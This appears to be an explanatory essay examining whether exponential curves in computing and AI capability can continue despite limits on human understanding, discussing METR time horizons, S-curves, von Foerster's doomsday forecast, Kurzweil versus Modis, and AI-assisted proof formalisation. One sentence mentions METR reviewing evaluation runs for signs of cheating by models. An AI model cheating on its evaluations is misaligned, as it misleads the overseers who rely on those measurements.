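# Can exponential technology curves continue into the 2030s and 2040s if people can only understand and act so fast?

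## The curves and the objection to extending them

Several measures of computing and artificial intelligence have grown by a roughly steady percentage for years, and forecasters often extend them by another decade or two. The best-known of these forecasters, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argued in a 2001 essay, "The Law of Accelerating Returns", that technological change as a whole grows exponentially. He expects it to become fast enough around 2045 to break with all earlier history, which he calls the singularity. More recent forecasters work from measurements of AI systems, and some of their curves are far steeper than his.

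A common objection to extending the curves is that people have to think of each improvement, understand it, approve it and put it to use, and nobody does these things twice as fast every few months. On this view the curves have to bend, probably well before the 2040s. The objection seems reasonable, but it combines several claims about different curves and different kinds of human slowness, and some of them are much stronger than others.

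### Doublings on a straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. Suppose a dollar buys one unit of computing today and the amount doubles every year. The dollar buys 1,024 units after ten years and a little over a million after twenty. The time each doubling takes, here one year, is the doubling time. A quantity that starts at x with doubling time d reaches x × 2^(t/d) after time t.

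On an ordinary chart, the first fifteen years of that example lie almost flat along the bottom and the rest rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, the same growth makes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

If the starting value of an extended exponential curve is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date for reaching any given level shifts by one doubling time, however far ahead that date is. An error in the doubling time grows with each year of the forecast. Growth also may not stay exponential. It can level off in an S-curve, or its doubling time can keep shrinking, which is hyperbolic growth.

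### The curves in dispute

Kurzweil's main curve is the price-performance of computing, the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Versions of his chart cover about 120 years and end with the Nvidia chips that AI companies now use. The length matters to his argument because the line runs through several changes of technology, and Kurzweil holds that people invent a new approach whenever the current one nears its limit.

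Moore's law concerns only the components on a chip. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore saw their density double roughly every year, and according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the pattern held for more than fifty years. In *When will the technological singularity occur?*, Baird (2013), a physicist who doubts the singularity, put the doubling time over the previous four decades at two years. Both figures are for components, which are a proxy for calculations per dollar, and neither is a measurement for 2026.

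AI training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that this compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, which means it doubled every six to seven and a half months. The post forecasts slower growth after 2030, when keeping up that rate would cost trillions of dollars.

The current argument centers on the time horizon curve from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR hires skilled professionals, times them on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and then gives AI agents six runs at each task. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*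 explains that this measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

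The doubling time depends on the start date. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* gives four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone. The post's guess was that growth would slow in 2026 and the doubling time would return to seven months by 2027, because much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a checkable result) and companies could not keep multiplying their spending on it.

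The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, that error would move the date at which any given horizon is reached by about five months, which hardly matters for a forecast about the 2040s. METR's stronger testers may also have taken the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time.

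The slope is much less certain over short stretches. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Going from 40 minutes to 12 hours in fourteen months means a doubling every 3.4 months, but the interval allows a doubling time anywhere from two months to nearly five.

Equal distances on the chart may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, is near the lower end of that flat range and o1, at 40 minutes, is just past its upper end, so some of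 the growth between them probably took little improvement in ability. The same isn't true of the growth since o1, which has all been above the flat range.

### Running the time horizon forward

If the horizon starts at 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches 2,048 hours after seven doublings, in September 2028. That is about what one person works in a year. By May 2040, after 42 doublings, it has grown by a factor of 4.4 trillion to some 35 billion work-years, roughly a decade of labour by everyone on Earth who has a job.

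With the older seven-month doubling time, the curve reaches one work-year in mid-2030 and about 134,000 work-years in 2040. The two curves start from the same point, but their 2040 values differ by a factor of about 260,000.

| Curve | Doubling time | Growth over 14 years if the rate holds | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 2 years | 128-fold | Baird |
| AI training compute | 6 to 7.5 months | 5 million- to 270 million-fold | *METR Time Horizons* |
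| Time horizon, trend since 2019 | 7 months | 17 million-fold | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| Time horizon, models of 2024–25 | 4 months | 4.4 trillion-fold | *METR Time Horizons* |

The figure of 35 billion work-years shouldn't be read as a forecast. METR counts work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. No single person can do such a task if it takes longer than a career. Forty years of work is about 80,000 hours, and the line passes that point in mid-2030 at the fast rate and in mid-2033 at the slow one.

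Measurement becomes difficult sooner, because testers have to time people doing the tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite, and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing a task that takes a person a year would take a year, and if the length of task the best models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in that time.

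For the 2040s, then, "the curve continues" cannot mean that this particular line goes on. It can mean that an input with a physical unit, such as calculations per dollar, keeps doubling, since that unit stays meaningful however high the number gets. But results need not grow in proportion to the input. As Baird observes, an architect with a computer twice as fast does not design a bridge twice as strong. The phrase can also mean that AI systems keep gaining at a similar pace on whatever tests people build once the old ones run out. This meaning is vaguer, and it is the one most people are arguing about.

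METR has already begun to build such tests. In November 2026 it updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, however, its staff found none of the results useful, though the grades had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models. Such grades show improvement but don't have a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

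The benchmark also may not track real work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the 16-hour figure, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours for 80% success, which is two doublings below the 16-hour figure, or eight months' delay. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, although commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed the 80% line rising more slowly for the newest models.

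From company data, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart are 33 to 41 times higher. He concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. His more serious claim is that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolated line between June and October 2026.

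OpenAI's own summary, *Research acceleration*, gives a different account. It reports that from March to October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At that modest level of success, the length of task they could handle had roughly doubled, or more, in seven months. Both accounts can be true if agents sometimes succeed at longer work but remain unreliable at short work. Neither is evidence that task length doubles every four months outside the benchmark.

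### The objection in four premises

Sceptics objected to extrapolated graphs long before METR drew one. *Singularity Objections* (McCabe, 2008) collected their objections, beginning with the simplest, that extrapolating a graph proves nothing. McCabe responded by citing causes instead of graphs: more processing power, better brain scanning, molecular nanotechnology and programs that evolve. Of these, only processing power looks much like what happened, but he was right that defending a trend requires a cause that will keep operating. The objection from human limits is better than the general one because it is based on a cause that would make the trend stop.

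Baird gives a plain version. Since people using tools drive technology forward, he writes, "such advances are limited by the human brain." Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. To continue the curve, each year must bring more changes than the last, or larger ones.
2. People must conceive, understand, approve or adopt those changes.
3. The human capacity to do this is nearly fixed.
4. Nothing can take people's place in doing it.

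If all four hold, the curve bends.

The first premise does not follow from exponential growth alone. A four-month doubling time means three doublings every year. If each doubling takes the same number of good ideas as the one before, a research staff of constant size could sustain that rate indefinitely. The objection therefore holds only if doublings get harder. Baird argues that they do, using the image of apples on a tall tree: most people who finish high school can apply Newton's law of gravity, but many physics PhDs cannot follow Einstein's field equations, and anyone who wants to improve on Einstein's work has to understand it first.

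The premise is easier to defend for the people who must adapt to new technology. Each doubling adds as much capability as all the earlier ones combined, so if the amount of change people must adapt to grows in proportion to capability, they have more to adapt to each time, even if the research gets no harder.

Premise 4 has held up worst. In 2013 Baird wrote that a computer only does faster what a person could do with pencil and paper, and that anything clever in its behaviour comes from a clever designer. That is hard to defend now that OpenAI's agents complete almost half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The narrower claim that nothing yet replaces people in deciding which work is worth doing still holds, and METR's evaluation-design test supports it for the models of 2026. It is unclear whether this narrower claim is enough to support the argument into the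 2040s.

"People can only understand and act so fast" also covers three separate limits. The first is comprehension, meaning what a human mind can grasp at all, or within a reasonable number of years. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's "complexity brake" is a limit of this kind, in which each advance in understanding a system makes the next one harder. The second is working speed, since someone who understands perfectly well still has to read the code, check the result and write the reply. The third is institutional speed. Companies have to settle budgets and parliaments have to hold readings and votes, which takes time however capable their members are. Hiring more people increases working speed up to a point, but it does little for comprehension and can make an institution slower.

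These limits could mean that AI systems or chips stop improving at the old rate, or that capability keeps climbing while its effects on medicine, wages or daily life lag behind. Evidence for the second conclusion is not evidence for the first, though people often confuse the two. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a tool, for example, even as the underlying technology keeps improving.

METR's own evaluation process is a small example. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which METR says should take about a day. In practice it usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review suspicious runs for signs of cheating. METR also lacks the capacity to test every release, and after the May update its chart still had no value for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Human work delayed the measurement without making the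 models less capable. If a law had required AI companies to wait for METR's result before training their next model, the same delay would have slowed the capability curve.

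## Whether steep growth must flatten

Premise 1, that continuing the curve takes more or larger changes every year, holds only if doublings get harder. Many critics think they eventually must, because steep growth in nature always levels off. Rabbits run out of grass and epidemics run out of people to infect, so these critics expect technology to run out of something too.

### Logistic and hyperbolic growth

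The standard formula for growth that levels off is the logistic:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which X reaches half the ceiling, and a sets the steepness. The curve follows from the rule dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M), in which growth depends on the current size of X and on how much room remains. While X is small compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When X reaches half the ceiling, that term equals one half, so the percentage growth rate has halved.

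The flattening of a logistic curve is hard to see early on. When the curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its beginning is higher by only p/(1 − p) times the curve's current value.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 25% | 33% | 4-fold |
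| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, suggests that nobody could confuse an exponential curve with one that levels off once they are 15% apart. That may be true for barrels of oil, but not for AI time horizons, which are much less certain. Even if time horizons were halfway to their ceiling, and so a factor of two below the old exponential, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide enough to hide the difference. Results from several successive models would eventually show the slower growth.

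Some researchers think growth is already starting to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data, one for base models and one for the later gains from training models to reason. It estimates that growth from base models was fastest just after September 2024, expects the same turning point for reasoning soon, and forecasts a plateau in the near future. The paper acknowledges that its comparison with METR's exponential isn't rigorous, since its model has more parameters. METR's measurements showed no general plateau by November. The flat range of task difficulty that Fithian found is another reason for caution, because models would cross it quickly and then seem to slow down even if their underlying ability improved steadily.

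Hyperbolic growth departs from the exponential in the other direction. Its formula is N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is now a fixed date in the future and K and k are constants. If k is 1, the quantity always doubles in half the time left before t₀. With 64 years left, the next three doublings take 32, 16 and 8 years. The formula reaches infinity at t₀, while an exponential is finite at every date.

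### Infinity on 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. Their reasoning, which SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts, was that people can communicate and form coalitions. Crowding might therefore help them solve problems, and their numbers might grow faster the more of them there were. The fit, in billions of people, was:

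N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, and they gave it a margin of five and a half years either way.

For 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people, and for the middle of 1993 it gives 5.6 billion, both close to the real numbers. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But for the start of 2020 the formula gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the actual population of just under 8 billion. The Slovene article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* puts the population in 2026 at about 8.3 billion. The predicted doomsday, 13 November 2026, has now passed. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* describes the "Doomsday Conference" that researchers held in Vienna to mark it.

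This forecast held for some three decades after publication, and during the 1970s and 1980s it beat most demographers, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). Von Foerster and his students also had what looked like a good argument for trusting it. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the population data of his time, and pointed out that they were extending a very long record by only 4%. The forecast eventually failed anyway, so a long record and a short extension are evidently not enough to make a forecast reliable. Continuing Kurzweil's 120-year chart to 2045 lengthens it by about a sixth, which is proportionally a larger extension than von Foerster's.

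The date was also less certain than the stated margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model, notes that a hyperbola reaching infinity around 2100 fits the data reasonably well too.

The formula failed because it was based on a mistaken idea of what caused the growth. The demographer Dean Spears explains in Último Segundo that the boom came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children, and death rates cannot keep falling at the same pace forever. Families then had fewer children. The world population's growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster had called for roughly that reduction and proposed heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Modis observes that only China imposed nationwide birth control by law.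 He thinks that as people elsewhere grew richer, they mostly found things they preferred to having more children.

Population growth therefore slowed long before people ran out of food or space. Anyone looking only for a physical limit would have missed the slowdown. The economist Javier Birchenall makes a related criticism in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, saying that von Foerster had treated a temporary demographic change as a timeless law. The date was von Foerster's own 115th birthday, and Time reported that he did not really believe in infinite population.

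The historian Henry Adams had extended acceleration to infinity before him. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal output, and later expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Both predicted dates have passed.

These failures count against hyperbolas more than against exponentials, which don't reach infinity at a finite date. They still matter for AI because METR's doubling time has itself been shrinking. A forecast that keeps the doubling time at its recent value extends an exponential, but one that has it continue to shrink makes the same assumption von Foerster did.

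### Growth that depends on counting people

The number of scientists is a closer precedent for technology than population growth, which depends on birth rates. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that science had grown exponentially for about three centuries, doubling roughly every fifteen years. The population was growing much more slowly, so scientists made up a rising share of it. Price pointed out that science could not grow another hundredfold, because there would then be more scientists than people. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, or about a century at that rate. He concluded that science was on a logistic curve and that its growth would have to slow within a lifetime or so.

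Price's argument doesn't depend on a theory of how research is done. Scientists are people, so their number cannot keep growing faster than the population. This limits how many scientists there can be, but not what they discover.

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) connects the two cases. In his reading of von Foerster's model, a growing population drove technological progress, which supported more people. This loop produced the hyperbola and broke when population growth slowed, even though technology kept improving. If he is right, the forecast of infinite population was also a forecast about technology, and it failed because the number of potential researchers stopped accelerating.

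### One more order of magnitude

Modis makes a much broader claim than Price. He argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, and he estimates how much growth is left.

The estimate starts from the "knee" of a curve, the place where it seems to shoot upward. An exponential has no real knee, because the apparent one moves with the vertical scale on an ordinary chart and disappears on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agrees, and uses the early internet to show what people mean by the word. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with far greater consequences.

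Modis therefore defines the knee as the moment when growth that still looks exponential begins to have serious effects on society. He argues that this cannot come later than about 13% of the ceiling, because the bend would by then be visible. Nor can it come much earlier than 10%, since young growth processes are fragile, as a seedling is when a rabbit can still eat it. His historical cases give somewhat wider limits:

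- Cumulative US oil production looked exponential until 1951. It stood at about 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, by which time cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport.
- World population had reached 8% of its ceiling around 1850.
- Transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors stood at about 12.5% of theirs when Modis was writing.

A process at its knee would thus grow to between seven and fourteen times its present level, which is about one order of magnitude, or only three or four doublings. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, that would take six to eight years, or somewhat longer as growth slowed, which falls far short of what Kurzweil needs.

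The cases don't support such a precise estimate. The 12.5% for transistors comes from Gordon Moore's expectation of three more doublings. Modis took the level after those doublings as the ceiling, which made the level at the time one eighth of it. Modis also mentions that in 1995 Moore had expected five more doublings, so the supposed ceiling had already changed once.

Modis has more trouble with world population. His S-curve for the years 1900 to 2009 has a ceiling on the order of ten billion people, while his curve for the whole period since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, in the year 2700. He calls the second ceiling very uncertain and gives it a margin of up to 75%, but it is more than a hundred times the first. The method's estimate of how much growth remains therefore depends heavily on which years he uses.

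A technology also doesn't need to reach a tenth of its final size before it matters. Its effect on society depends on how capable and how common it is now, not on how far it will eventually grow.

### When a new technology takes over

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he has always accepted S-curves for individual technologies. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors then replaced the tubes, and integrated circuits followed. By his count computing has passed through five such technologies, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He argues that calculations per dollar stay on a single exponential curve because each new technology starts its steep phase as the old one flattens.

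He also rejects most of Modis's examples. He argues that car deaths, AIDS cases and GDP are not information technologies, and that communication is better measured in bits per dollar than by the number of internet users. "Obviously the number of people doing anything is going to saturate," he writes, a point on which he and Price agree.

In his account, new technologies come from better algorithms as well as faster hardware. He cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms contributed the remaining factor of 43,000.

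Modis had anticipated the argument from succession. He says a series of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve, as the discovery of the stable chemical elements did in four waves over three centuries. Suppose one technology provides ten doublings before it is exhausted, the next provides five, the next two and a half, and so on. Even if new technologies keep arriving forever, together they never provide more than twenty doublings, or about a millionfold improvement. If each technology provides ten doublings instead, the total improvement has no ceiling.

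Kurzweil is wrong to dismiss this as irrelevant. His long-run chart does show that computing has not so far run short of new technologies in the way the arithmetic assumes. But it records only about four changes of technology, and people had to invent the replacement each time. The chart also covers a field where replacements came, and nobody draws a century-long exponential for something like the speed of cars. Modis mentions that example, in which speeds stopped rising because drivers no longer wanted to go faster.

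Kurzweil takes the shrinking time between major innovations as a sign of acceleration, but Modis sees rapid turnover as a sign that a technology is nearing its end. He holds that product generations get longer until a technology is half exhausted and then get shorter. From the lifetimes of Windows versions, he calculated in 2012 that Microsoft's operating systems were between 69% and 80% exhausted.

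### Which lines can be extended

Kurzweil has also set limits on extrapolation. He had plotted major turning points in biology and technology on a chart, which the blogger Kevin Drum extended. The writer Kevin Kelly cited that extension when criticising Kurzweil's reasoning, and Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, and one shows time before the present, so it never reaches zero. Extending the line squeezes ever more turning points into the last moments before the present, whichever year the chart counts back from.

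Kurzweil says a trend line can be extended only if time is plotted on a linear axis and the quantity on a logarithmic one. The forecaster must also check that technologies exist to support further growth and that they will not saturate. Von Foerster's chart fails the first condition because it plots population against the time left until doomsday, with both axes logarithmic. METR's chart has the right axes, but it can't establish whether the second condition is met, because that depends on what is making the models better and how long that can continue. Kurzweil therefore concedes a good deal to his critics, since under his rule a straight line alone is not a reason to expect growth to continue at the same rate.

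In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess objects to Kurzweil's claims about progress as a whole. Bess reads him as saying that progress doubles in 14 years, then again in 7, then in 3.5. After fifteen doublings, which take less than 28 years in total, a doubling takes about eight hours. All the technological change of the twentieth century would then fit into a working day, a result Bess considers absurd and attributes to the nature of exponential growth.

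The absurdity comes from halving the doubling time at every step, which makes the growth hyperbolic. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, and we measure progress in blocks equal to twenty years at the starting rate, the first block takes 12.5 years and the second takes 6.6, close to Bess's first two numbers. The next two take 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the blocks keep shrinking more and more slowly. It would take more than 140 years for a block to fit into eight hours. Progress that fast is just as hard to imagine, but it is too far off to count against a forecast for the 2040s.

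Modis compiled 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet and fitted two curves to them. The accelerating curve predicted new milestones in 2009 and 2015, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. The logistic curve, which eventually flattens, put the next milestone in 2033. The accelerating curve has plainly failed, although Modis admits that the list was weak and partly his own guesswork.

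### How far off the ceiling is

Bess's other example is a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles until it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so a reaction that starts with one atom cannot double more than about 81 times. Nobody has an equivalent count for technology. Kurzweil estimated in 2012 that the physics of computation allowed a further improvement of trillions of times. A trillionfold improvement would take about forty doublings, or forty years at one doubling a year and eighty at Moore's pace of one every two years.

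Raising any ceiling on growth a thousandfold delays flattening by ten doublings. That is twenty years for a curve that doubles every two years, but only three years and four months for one that doubles every four months. The general argument that growth must flatten therefore counts much more against METR's curve than against Kurzweil's, though it doesn't show when either will flatten. Late flattening may not help the sceptic much, because a curve can flatten after passing the level needed for superhuman intelligence. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge, commenting on Modis, wrote that the critical question is what level of computing and software would be enough for such intelligence, and whether progress will reach it.

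Premise 1 is better supported where growth depends on a number of people, since population, scientists and internet users all have an obvious ceiling. Calculations per dollar are not a count of people, but people have so far produced every technology in Kurzweil's succession, and the number of researchers behind Moore's law has risen steeply to keep its pace. If a curve needs ever more researchers, Price's limit applies to it indirectly.

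How soon the population limit applies depends on how fast the number of researchers has to grow. Suppose one person in a thousand works on a technology. If that workforce has to double every ten years, it takes a century to absorb the whole population, so the limit would matter little in the 2040s. If it has to double every year, that takes only ten years. Both calculations assume human researchers. Alexander suggests that AI could turn money into researchers, in which case the size of the population would no longer set the limit.

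## Whether people must understand what is built

A larger research staff, human or artificial, helps little if nobody understands the subject well enough to improve on it. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued, against Kurzweil, that AI would not reach the human level by 2045, largely because people would not understand intelligence well enough by then to build it.

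### The complexity brake

Faster chips don't produce a mind without the right software. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves saw only three ways to get that software: researchers could work out in detail how the brain thinks, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.

To work out by 2045 how the brain thinks, brain science would have to speed up enormously, since researchers had barely started on the foundations of cognition. Allen and Greaves saw no sign of this, because discoveries such as long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connection between two neurons, had come at irregular intervals. They also argued that each level of understanding leads to a more complicated one, which they called the complexity brake. Duplicating a brain runs into the same difficulty, because no one can turn even a good scan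 into a working model without knowing how the parts behave. They thought AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch, wasn't improving exponentially, and they expected the brake to apply there too.

The brake could be very strong. If each level of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before, ten levels take 1,023 times as much work as the first. A research community whose cumulative work doubled every five years would complete only about one level in that time. But Allen and Greaves gave no figure for how fast the difficulty rises. This is AI Impacts' main criticism, because without measurements of how far research has to go and how fast it is moving, nobody can tell whether it will be too slow to get there by a particular date.

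Kurzweil replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that the essay cited only his 2001 article and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. The complaint may be fair, but it has no bearing on the brake. The 43,000-fold improvement in algorithms that he later cited against Modis is more relevant because it is a measured gain in software, though the gain was in production planning, a much narrower problem than cognition.

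The blogger Lincoln Cannon had already challenged the brake in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that people can simulate a system they don't understand if they can scan it in enough detail. The resolution of brain scans was improving exponentially, so he expected simulated brains sometime this century and believed that a detailed enough simulation would really think. Allen and Greaves had objected that a scan must capture how a brain behaves over time as well as its structure. Cannon agreed, but pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity, and saw no reason why such scanning should stop improving.

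His example has held up poorly. Functional imaging tracks blood flow through regions that each contain many neurons, so it falls far short of recording what every neuron does, and the AI systems of 2026 did not come from brain scans. His principle that people can build something without understanding it has held up much better.

### Building without the science

The models on METR's chart came from the third route, building from scratch. Engineers set up a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and train it by repeatedly changing the numbers to improve its output. They choose the network's general design, its data and the measure of success, but they don't specify how the finished system should debug a program or prove a theorem. Nobody can simply look at the numbers afterwards to see what method it uses.

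Deep learning, which is this kind of training applied to networks with many layers, has therefore produced capable software without the science of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Its engineers mostly need to understand how to train networks. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so developers need about a third as much calculation as the year before to reach a given result, such as the performance of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. Most of the gain came from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs among them.

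Developers also rely on scaling laws. These formulas, fitted to past training runs, relate a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. Genewein and colleagues call them highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes fail. An engineer can use such a formula to plan a larger model without knowing why the formula holds.

This refutes the claim that understanding the brain has to come first. The complexity brake could still apply to AI research, though. Funding, computing power and the number of researchers have all risen steeply over the same years, and a steady threefold gain could mean that improvements were getting harder to find and the growing effort just made up for it. The date that Allen and Greaves disputed, 2045, is also still nearly two decades away.

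### The burden of knowledge

In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones made a claim related to the complexity brake, but about researchers rather than the subject they study. He argued that newcomers must master earlier work before improving on it, as in Baird's example of Einstein, and that the amount to learn keeps growing, which he called the burden of knowledge. They can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or by specialising more narrowly, which means they need collaborators. In records of individual inventors, Jones found that they were getting older before their first invention, changing fields less often and working in larger teams.

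Longer training alone would slow progress only gradually. Suppose researchers work from age 25 to 65, and every thirty years a new generation needs five more years of training than the last. The next generation would work for 35 years instead of 40, and a modest increase in the number of researchers would make up for that loss of one eighth.

Specialisation may slow progress more, because an idea that joins two fields then needs two people who can understand each other. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that in mathematics, someone who knows both analysis and geometry well already counts as a polymath, specialists often can't follow even the abstracts of papers from another area, and some areas have fewer than a dozen researchers. When Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, wanted someone to check a proof in 2020, nobody else knew the subject well enough. He turned to mathematicians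 who write proofs in a form that a computer can check, and they confirmed it after half a year.

Division of labour is the oldest reply to Jones. Nobody has to know everything if people can rely on what others have established. For example, a mathematician can use a theorem without being able to prove it. Software takes this further because a programmer can use a component without reading its code. The company AxiomMath is attempting something similar for mathematics. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, its AI agents translated some 7,654 pages of a reference work on algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. AxiomMath expects people and AI agents to build on these results.

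A computer-checked proof isn't necessarily a good basis for further work. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a result on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The mathematicians already working on the formalisation found that cleaning up the generated code wasn't worth the effort, so they discarded it and wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI.

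A machine that can hold far more of a field than any person weakens the burden of knowledge more directly. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that a person needs several days or even weeks to translate one page of a textbook proof into code that a computer can check. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A team led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been working on the same theorem since 2024 and planned to continue, because they wanted a more modern proof that people could use.

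### Inventing, checking and using

People may need to understand a technology to invent it, to check that it works or to use it, and these tasks require very different amounts of knowledge. A pilot can fly a plane without being able to calculate the airflow over its wings, but the engineer who certifies the wings has to know when to trust that calculation. Limits on human understanding can slow the growth of a technology's capabilities, rather than just delay their effects, only if inventing or checking the technology depends on that understanding.

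Mathematics in autumn 2026 is a good test, because mathematicians had traditionally accepted a proof only after other people had followed it. In early September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down even when the flow starts out smooth. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that solutions can blow up in finite time in the forced version of the problem, where an outside force acts on the fluid.

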